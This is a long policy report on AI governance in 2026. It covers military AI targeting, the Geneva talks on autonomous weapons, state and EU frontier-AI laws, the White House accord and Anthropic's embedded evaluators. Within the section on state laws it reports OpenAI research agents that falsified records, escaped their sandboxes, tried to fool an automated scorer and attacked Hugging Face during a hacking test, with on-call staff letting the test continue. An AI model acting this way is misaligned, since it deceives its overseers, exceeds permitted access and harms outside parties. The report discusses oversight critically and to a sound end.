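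The officers' account is still broadly credible, since several people described similar practices that reflect badly on their own side. The denial does not establish how carefully officers reviewed targets in practice, because an army can require an independent examination of every target while its officers spend 20 seconds on each. Only records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a name would settle that question, and the military has not released any.

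Lavender also exposes a gap in the American rules. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, and software that recommends people to attack is not one by the usual definition. If an officer accepts the recommendation and a pilot drops the bomb, a human has selected the target, so the senior review never takes place. CSIS proposes treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system. But such software also sorts maps and intelligence reports, and a full weapons review of every update would be very slow.

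### American targeting since 2026

The United States now uses AI in a similar role. Two outlets relayed a Washington Post report on the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* reports that the military used Anthropic's AI to detect and destroy nearly 1,000 targets, while *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, from the Ukrainian outlet Главком, reports that the AI only identified about 1,000. The second account claims less and fits better with what a language model does. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers can work at once and may have prepared some targets before the war.

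In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried Bloomberg's report. Under current practice, which the doctrine calls "human in the loop", a person starts each action. The doctrine describes a future move to systems in which AI starts the action and a person monitors it, and adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

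The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That could be true today, and the new chapter could still be accurate about the future. Directive 3000.09 would not stop the change, since it permits autonomous weapons that pass the reviews. A person who only monitors a system has less chance to prevent a mistake than one who must act before the system can proceed, especially when the system is faster.

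The revision adds material on reducing harm to civilians, which the Joint Staff called a key update. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. The article gives no evidence that AI chose the school. The latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders know about the new one only because a journalist saw it.

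### Declarations without the largest powers

Governments have tried to agree on common rules in several forums, starting with voluntary ones. The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which asks states to conduct legal reviews of weapons, test them, give senior officials oversight and keep the ability to switch systems off. These commitments closely resemble Directive 3000.09, so the United States had to change little to meet them.

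| Date | Text | Support | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | About 60 states | Both joined |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration | More than 50 states in time | China did not join |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | About 60 states | China declined |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | 35 of 85 states present | Both declined |

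None of these texts is legally binding, yet the two countries with the most advanced AI would not endorse even general principles in 2026. Domestic law does not provide binding rules either. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Supporters of a treaty argue that machines should not decide to kill people without human control, and that it is unclear who is accountable for a wrongful death when a machine chose the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest. This would still allow most missile defences. The committee's adviser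 Richard Lennane pointed out that treaties have changed how armies use chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, as Главком reported.

Opponents of a treaty, including the United States and Russia, have argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. They have a point, because an attack on civilians is illegal whatever the weapon. However, the law covers the attack itself and does not specify how much control a person must keep. The United States also says that AI can make strikes more precise and spare civilians, and that its rivals use such systems with little regard for human oversight. If it is right about its rivals, a treaty that only careful states obeyed would put those states at a disadvantage.

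Two practical problems make an agreement harder. States have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, and verification is much harder than with landmines. An inspector can find a mine, but two drones may differ only in a software setting that determines whether an operator has to approve an attack, and someone could change that setting after the inspection.

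In early September 2026 negotiators met to finish a draft text. American and Russian diplomats worked on it for about 15 hours in a closed session and removed several safeguards, according to three people cited in a Washington Post report that Fakti.bg relayed. They cut requirements that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that states take ethics into account. They also cut a clause requiring a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike, which addressed the problem the Lavender officers described. Both delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The American position is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which requires testers to show that a weapon will "function as anticipated", though a government may accept a rule for itself that it will not accept from others.

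The review conference in November was meant to decide what to do with the draft. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Early on 21 November the conference settled on two more years of work.

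Accounts of this result differ in tone. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed how little the states had agreed, and NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) pointed out that the decision creates no new restrictions. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" because states will now draft an instrument and their experts may recommend that it become binding. The decision still falls short of the goal of the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

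In October, 163 states supported a call for negotiations in a vote in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough. The Geneva convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did with landmines in 1997. That would produce stronger rules, but probably without the countries building most of the weapons.

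## State and European laws on frontier developers

Binding rules have come faster for the companies that build AI than for weapons. California's law on frontier developers took effect on 1 January 2026, and the laws of New York and Illinois start a year later. In the European Union, duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

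California lawmakers built on the safety frameworks that companies were already writing. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature called these frameworks an industry best practice but noted that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. Frameworks had been voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish one and follow it.

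### One new model under four laws

Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue finishes training a model in early 2028, when all the provisions will apply, and wants to sell it in the three states and in Europe.

The company first has to work out which rules cover the model. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", whatever its developer earns. GPT-4 would be above the EU threshold but well below the states' threshold.

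The company must then publish its framework. Under SB 53, the framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the safeguards tied to them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the response to incidents. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, such as a model that gets around oversight. This requirement is a real addition because company frameworks have often been weak on internal deployment.

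The framework must address "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition and nearly the same ten subjects.

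By the day of release, the company must publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can meet this last requirement by saying so. The rule closes the gaps that Google and OpenAI used in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. A company cannot postpone the report by calling a release experimental, and a model above the computing threshold stays covered when a better one appears.

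Every three months the company also sends the states a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use. In California it may choose another reasonable schedule on its own, while in New York the regulator has to agree to the change.

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the requirement resembles a licence but does not screen out companies with dangerous models. The penalty for filing late is $1,000 a day.

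Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the company can keep them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy, even though the report is meant to help them enforce the law.

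*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this audit with earlier laws that relied on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance. The audit is a real but limited improvement, because an auditor must report that a company complied if it fully followed its framework, even if the framework is weak.

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers than the state laws do. They must test their models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice describes one way to comply, but companies can choose another. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

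Under the Code, a company divides each main risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when a model will reach the next tier. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, after adding a safety margin for weak tests and safeguards that may fail. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. This rule is the closest any of the four laws comes to the duty to hold back. Anthropic and Google accepted it in Europe, although neither has so broad a duty in its own current framework.

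The company sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office by the day of release, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. It must attach at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test, and more if the Office requests them. Because the company cannot pick the samples, officials may notice when a reassuring score came from a badly designed test. A company that used no independent evaluators must justify that choice.

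California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code allows two days for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
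|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
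| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | No yearly audit; the Commission can evaluate a model |
| Power to stop a release | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

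The European Commission can fine a company that refuses a request under *Article 93*. For the imagined company, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. The Californian maximum is $1 million, which the company earns in less than an hour. A company of that size would worry more about publicity, lawsuits and its standing with regulators than about the Californian fine.

### What the laws leave to the company

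None of these laws specifies how much risk is acceptable. In the three states, a company could comply by following a framework whose threshold is so high that no model would ever reach it. The Code is stricter because the company must justify its criteria to a regulator who can disagree, but the company still proposes them.

There is a case for this restraint, because nobody can yet measure very accurately the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and a number written into law in 2025 might look misjudged by 2028. Developers also know their models better than legislators do. But letting companies choose the limits they must obey satisfies the researchers' first request, for limits fixed in advance, only in form.

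The company can also change the limit. Under the state laws, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore relax a rule, release a model the next day and publish the relaxed rule almost a month later. Readers would get some clue from the release-day report, which must describe the steps taken to follow the framework. These laws allow changes like Anthropic's rewriting of its pause promise.

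Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks may also tempt them to promise less. A prosecutor can more easily prove a violation of a framework that sets a numerical limit and names a decision-maker than of one that says "we may consider further measures." Anthropic responded to SB 53 in December 2025 by publishing a separate compliance framework and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This lets a company experiment with stricter promises without legal risk, but the state may be unable to enforce its best-known promises. California does define a framework broadly enough that its attorney general could argue that the voluntary document counts as one.

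Developers with low revenue are also exempt from some requirements. A start-up with billions from investors but less than $500 million in sales must report incidents and publish a short notice about each new frontier model, but it does not need a framework. The civil penalties in all three states apply only to large developers. California's lawmakers wanted to spare smaller companies but acknowledged that those companies' models might one day need further legislation.

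The state laws also exclude much of what the Pentagon does. Their definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal government activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A state therefore could not use these laws to restore the limits on military use that Anthropic lost.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a critical safety incident under California law. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's agents falsified records and escaped their sandboxes, but they mostly tried to fool an automated scorer, and they did so during a hacking test.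 The European Code explicitly lists cyberattacks by a model, but it is unclear whether the Code applies to a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

Even a clear duty to report would not have led to earlier disclosure, because the reporting periods begin when the developer learns of an incident, and OpenAI disclosed its part a day after it found out. Monitoring and isolating tests would have helped more, but the state laws do not specifically require either.

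Employees may notice problems that a company's systems miss. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on older whistleblower laws. New York's act has no section on retaliation.

### Effects so far

The law's clearest effect is the new and fuller frameworks that the Future of Life Institute noticed as legal deadlines approached. The timing makes the law a likely cause, at least for companies that had ignored or delayed their voluntary promises. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had frameworks long before, the law mainly makes it harder to withdraw them.

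In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation of a breach. The watchdog, which had graded companies on their Seoul promises, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Because OpenAI was treating the model as High in cyber ability, the group argued, the framework required safeguards against the model acting on unwanted goals of its own, and OpenAI had not put them in place.

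OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to act independently over long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that second ability. OpenAI may well be right about what it meant, but an outsider reading the framework could not have known about the extra condition. The dispute is also about a sentence that OpenAI wrote and can now rewrite. Before SB 53, the same dispute would have been about the company's reputation. Now the attorney general, and nobody else, can sue for a penalty.

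The number of incidents companies have reported is unknown. California exempts the reports from its public records law and must start producing anonymous summaries from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois' by 2029. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed report could help an attacker, but a simple count would be of little use to attackers and would show whether companies are using the reporting system.

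The European Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old. They include requesting information, obtaining access to models and having a model recalled. A request for information can go unnoticed unless the Commission or the company announces it, and it does not mean that the company has broken the rules. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had warned that the AI Office was understaffed. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

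No fine or binding order against a frontier developer under these laws appears to be public as of early December 2026. None was possible yet in New York or Illinois. In California and the EU, the lack of public fines or orders is only weak evidence of either good compliance or lax enforcement, because investigations often take longer than the laws have been in force.

### The stricter bills that came first

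California and New York both began with stronger bills. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes California's SB 1047 of 2024 as a stricter version of SB 53. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to another law firm, Fisher Phillips, SB 53 omits the earlier bill's rigid testing regime and its requirement for a "kill switch" to shut a model down, and allows 15 days instead of 72 hours for incident reports. Fisher Phillips also says SB 1047 would have imposed strict liability, though the bill's final text was closer to a duty of reasonable care.

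SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Critics argued that developers would be held responsible for what others did with their models, that publishing model weights would become too risky, and that Congress should decide such matters. After winning amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

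Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. His point about smaller models is fair, but exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Size can therefore hardly have been his decisive objection, and SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented the new law as a blueprint for other states. A California Legislature analysis lists the advocacy group Encode among the law's sponsors, so some campaigners for stronger rules accepted the lighter version.

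New York also weakened its bill before it became law. The first version of the RAISE bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if the developer determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final law has no such prohibition, and its maximum fines are a tenth as large.

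Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her earlier complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The term "unreasonable risk" is vague. Lawmakers could have defined it or had a regulator define it, but they replaced much of the bill with California's text, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. They kept the 72-hour deadline and gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, including further reporting requirements.

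The Illinois bill met much less resistance. MeriTalk reports that it passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Two larger states had already imposed the main duties, so the audit was the only large new burden, and companies have until 2028 to prepare for it.

### Lobbying and the case for one national rule

Opponents of state rules have also turned to elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that can accept unlimited donations, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

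This money came too late to affect the veto of SB 1047. It may have influenced Hochul's changes, which came a few months after the fund's launch, but the timing alone doesn't prove that, and she gave a different reason. It more likely affects legislators elsewhere, who now know that sponsoring such a bill can draw a well-funded opponent.

A federal override would remove the need to fight state by state. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump issued an executive order that, according to IAPP, seeks to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and reduced broadband funding. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the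 RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order.

At least one federal proposal would go further than the state laws. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would make outside testing compulsory and create a power to hold back a release, which no state has done. Congress has enacted neither this bill nor a general override of state AI laws.

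The case for a single national rule is stronger than its association with deregulation suggests. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warned of an emerging patchwork of state laws. A model released in one state is available in all of them, so one legislature can in effect set terms for the whole country. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers, while California sends its incident reports to an emergency office known mainly for handling fires and earthquakes.

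So far, though, the state laws differ only slightly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three states' laws share a core template. A company that reports within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will have done most of what the other two states require, and a firm with over $500 million in revenue can afford the remaining paperwork. The burden would grow if New York's new office used its rule-making power freely or if a fourth state passed a very different law.

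The rules could also become uniform without Congress first abolishing the state laws. All three states' laws let companies meet state reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists. California and New York would accept a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as their own. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act, if that law also requires independent audits at least as demanding as its own.

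## The 2026 White House accord and pledges to slow down

While the states wrote laws, the federal government kept to voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. He seemed to be reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Testing before release was part of what researchers had asked for, but developers could decline it, and the scheme would not cover models kept for internal use.

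Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. In July, AI company staff published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

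*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summarised the plan in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, which it could do because that step, unlike the other two, doesn't depend on governments.

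According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which most reports still call xAI, supported the call to slow down. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Within three weeks of the essay, Trump and Huang had signed an AI safety accord alongside the leaders of the companies that wanted to slow down. They could all sign because the accord does not mention the pace of development.

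### Four layers of control

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord concerns today's frontier models, not the superintelligence that campaigners wanted prohibited in 2025. Officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

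The one-page accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's operative wording.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How much ability is too dangerous |
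| Internal team | Empower staff to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
| Outside auditor | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Who the auditor is, what the auditor tests and how often |
| Board committee | Appoint an independent committee of directors to oversee the controls and receive the reports | What happens if a problem cannot be fixed |

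Suppose a monitoring program, which is part of the first layer, notices an agent scanning the company's network. The internal team should check that the alert reaches someone who acts on it, the auditor should later test whether this happens reliably, and the directors should hear about it if it doesn't. In June, OpenAI received such an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, and its on-call staff let the test continue. A working second layer might have changed that decision, but only if the internal team had the authority to overrule the people running the test, which the accord does not guarantee.

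The first layer covers models in training as well as those in use, which improves on rules that apply only at release. The wording on hacking is a direct response to the events of the summer. The voluntary commitments that Biden secured in 2023 had no equivalent of the auditor or the board committee. But the 2023 signatories promised to publish reports on their models and to protect unreleased weights, neither of which is covered by any of the four layers.

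The third layer comes closest to the outside testing that researchers had requested. But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company, so weak controls that work as designed would pass, as they would under Illinois' compulsory audit. Illinois requires the company to publish a summary of the result, whereas under the accord the auditor's report goes to the board committee. According to Business Standard, the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

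The accord also sets no danger limits, no deadline for creating the four layers and no penalty for ignoring them. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories said they would carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law required it, and that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. They will also meet to agree on standards, which could supply much of what is missing, though the companies would be writing these standards for themselves.

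Several guests at the White House did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Alex Karp of Palantir and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Microsoft and Amazon had made both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, but not the latest ones. No Chinese or European company signed.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, its stated purpose is to keep America the world leader in AI. Trump did not set it up to check compliance with the accord, though it may still recommend stricter rules.

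### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic had promised outside evaluators before it signed the accord, and it named them on 15 October. They are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, because a bank always knows its own risks better than an outsider does. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admitted the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiner and cannot dismiss them.

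Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. They have signed binding agreements, and METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

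Anthropic withholds architecture details from the evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share such details when a risk justifies it. The restriction could matter if, for instance, a design change let a model do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. That would weaken the monitoring of written reasoning, and an evaluator would want to know about it early.

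METR's publishing rights are more generous than its access. It can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without a company veto. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR may say publicly that a removal was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms took some bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

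Only METR has this much freedom so far. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish;
- those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to removals that they may dispute in public;
- those in the third have employee-like access and similar publishing rights to the second.

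SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about the value of the announcement. John Strand, who owns a security testing company, called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it was better than nothing but argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examinations involve whole teams and draw on decades of practice, whereas six researchers who must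 read a company's internal reports and also design their own tests will leave a lot unread. He would call the arrangement a pilot.

Krell is probably right about coverage. His objection is weaker if the evaluators' job is to notice large, specific problems, such as a test that staff have allowed to continue after an alert, and to report them publicly. Six people could have done that at OpenAI in June if they had been looking in the right place. The blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for the commitment and OpenAI for matching it, but thinks neither has delivered fully employee-like access, because both also have intellectual property to hide. Anthropic's list of excluded subjects at least partly supports his view.

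### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR's best-known findings about Anthropic come from an earlier project, which began well before the embedded programme. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers studied how fast the company's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from using AI to build AI. Anthropic gave them data on training and computing power, shared test results for unreleased models, and let them interview staff. METR published its report on 5 November.

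By October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to an estimate in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is based largely on an index that combines scores on many tests. On Anthropic's version of this index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

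METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was much less sure of this number. Human researchers still run the work and use the models mainly as assistants. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

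The estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster at those than at the rest of research. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.

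Inside access let the study include results for unreleased models. As thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, those results made it hard to argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos. A reader could have argued this from the public models alone. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models.

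Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that it had "redacted a lot". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic, because the same information is commercially valuable. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

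Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. It finished the last one in September or October, around the time Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down. That training run may have started before his essay appeared, so the timing does not make his call insincere, but the call had not visibly slowed the company by the end of October.

### Amodei's five principles

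On 30 November Amodei published the second essay, in which he went from voluntary steps to legislation. He proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, with independent audits of the assessments.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out compulsory tests.
3. Embedded evaluators would assess safety practices from inside the companies.
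4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work.
5. The law would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The fifth principle sets a limit in advance and imposes a duty to hold back, and the government, rather than the developer, would enforce it. No American law has a similar provision. The principle is also considerably stricter than Anthropic's own policy, which since February has made a delay depend on what competitors do.

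For the fourth principle, Amodei suggested that a developer should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. This rule would apply to internal deployment, which most earlier proposals did not cover. Anthropic has recently completed a new internal model every month or two, so if each counted as much more capable, the company might finish training the next model before it could use the last one for research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants from Congress. The difference makes sense if a longer wait is safe for the company only when its rivals must wait too. But it also means that Anthropic currently has a safety margin that its chief executive considers too small for a law.

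Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. thezvi agreed on both points but doubted that the first two principles would have much effect as they stand. Developers already test their models before release, and he sees no way to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He asked who would audit the reports and who would decide whether they were good enough.

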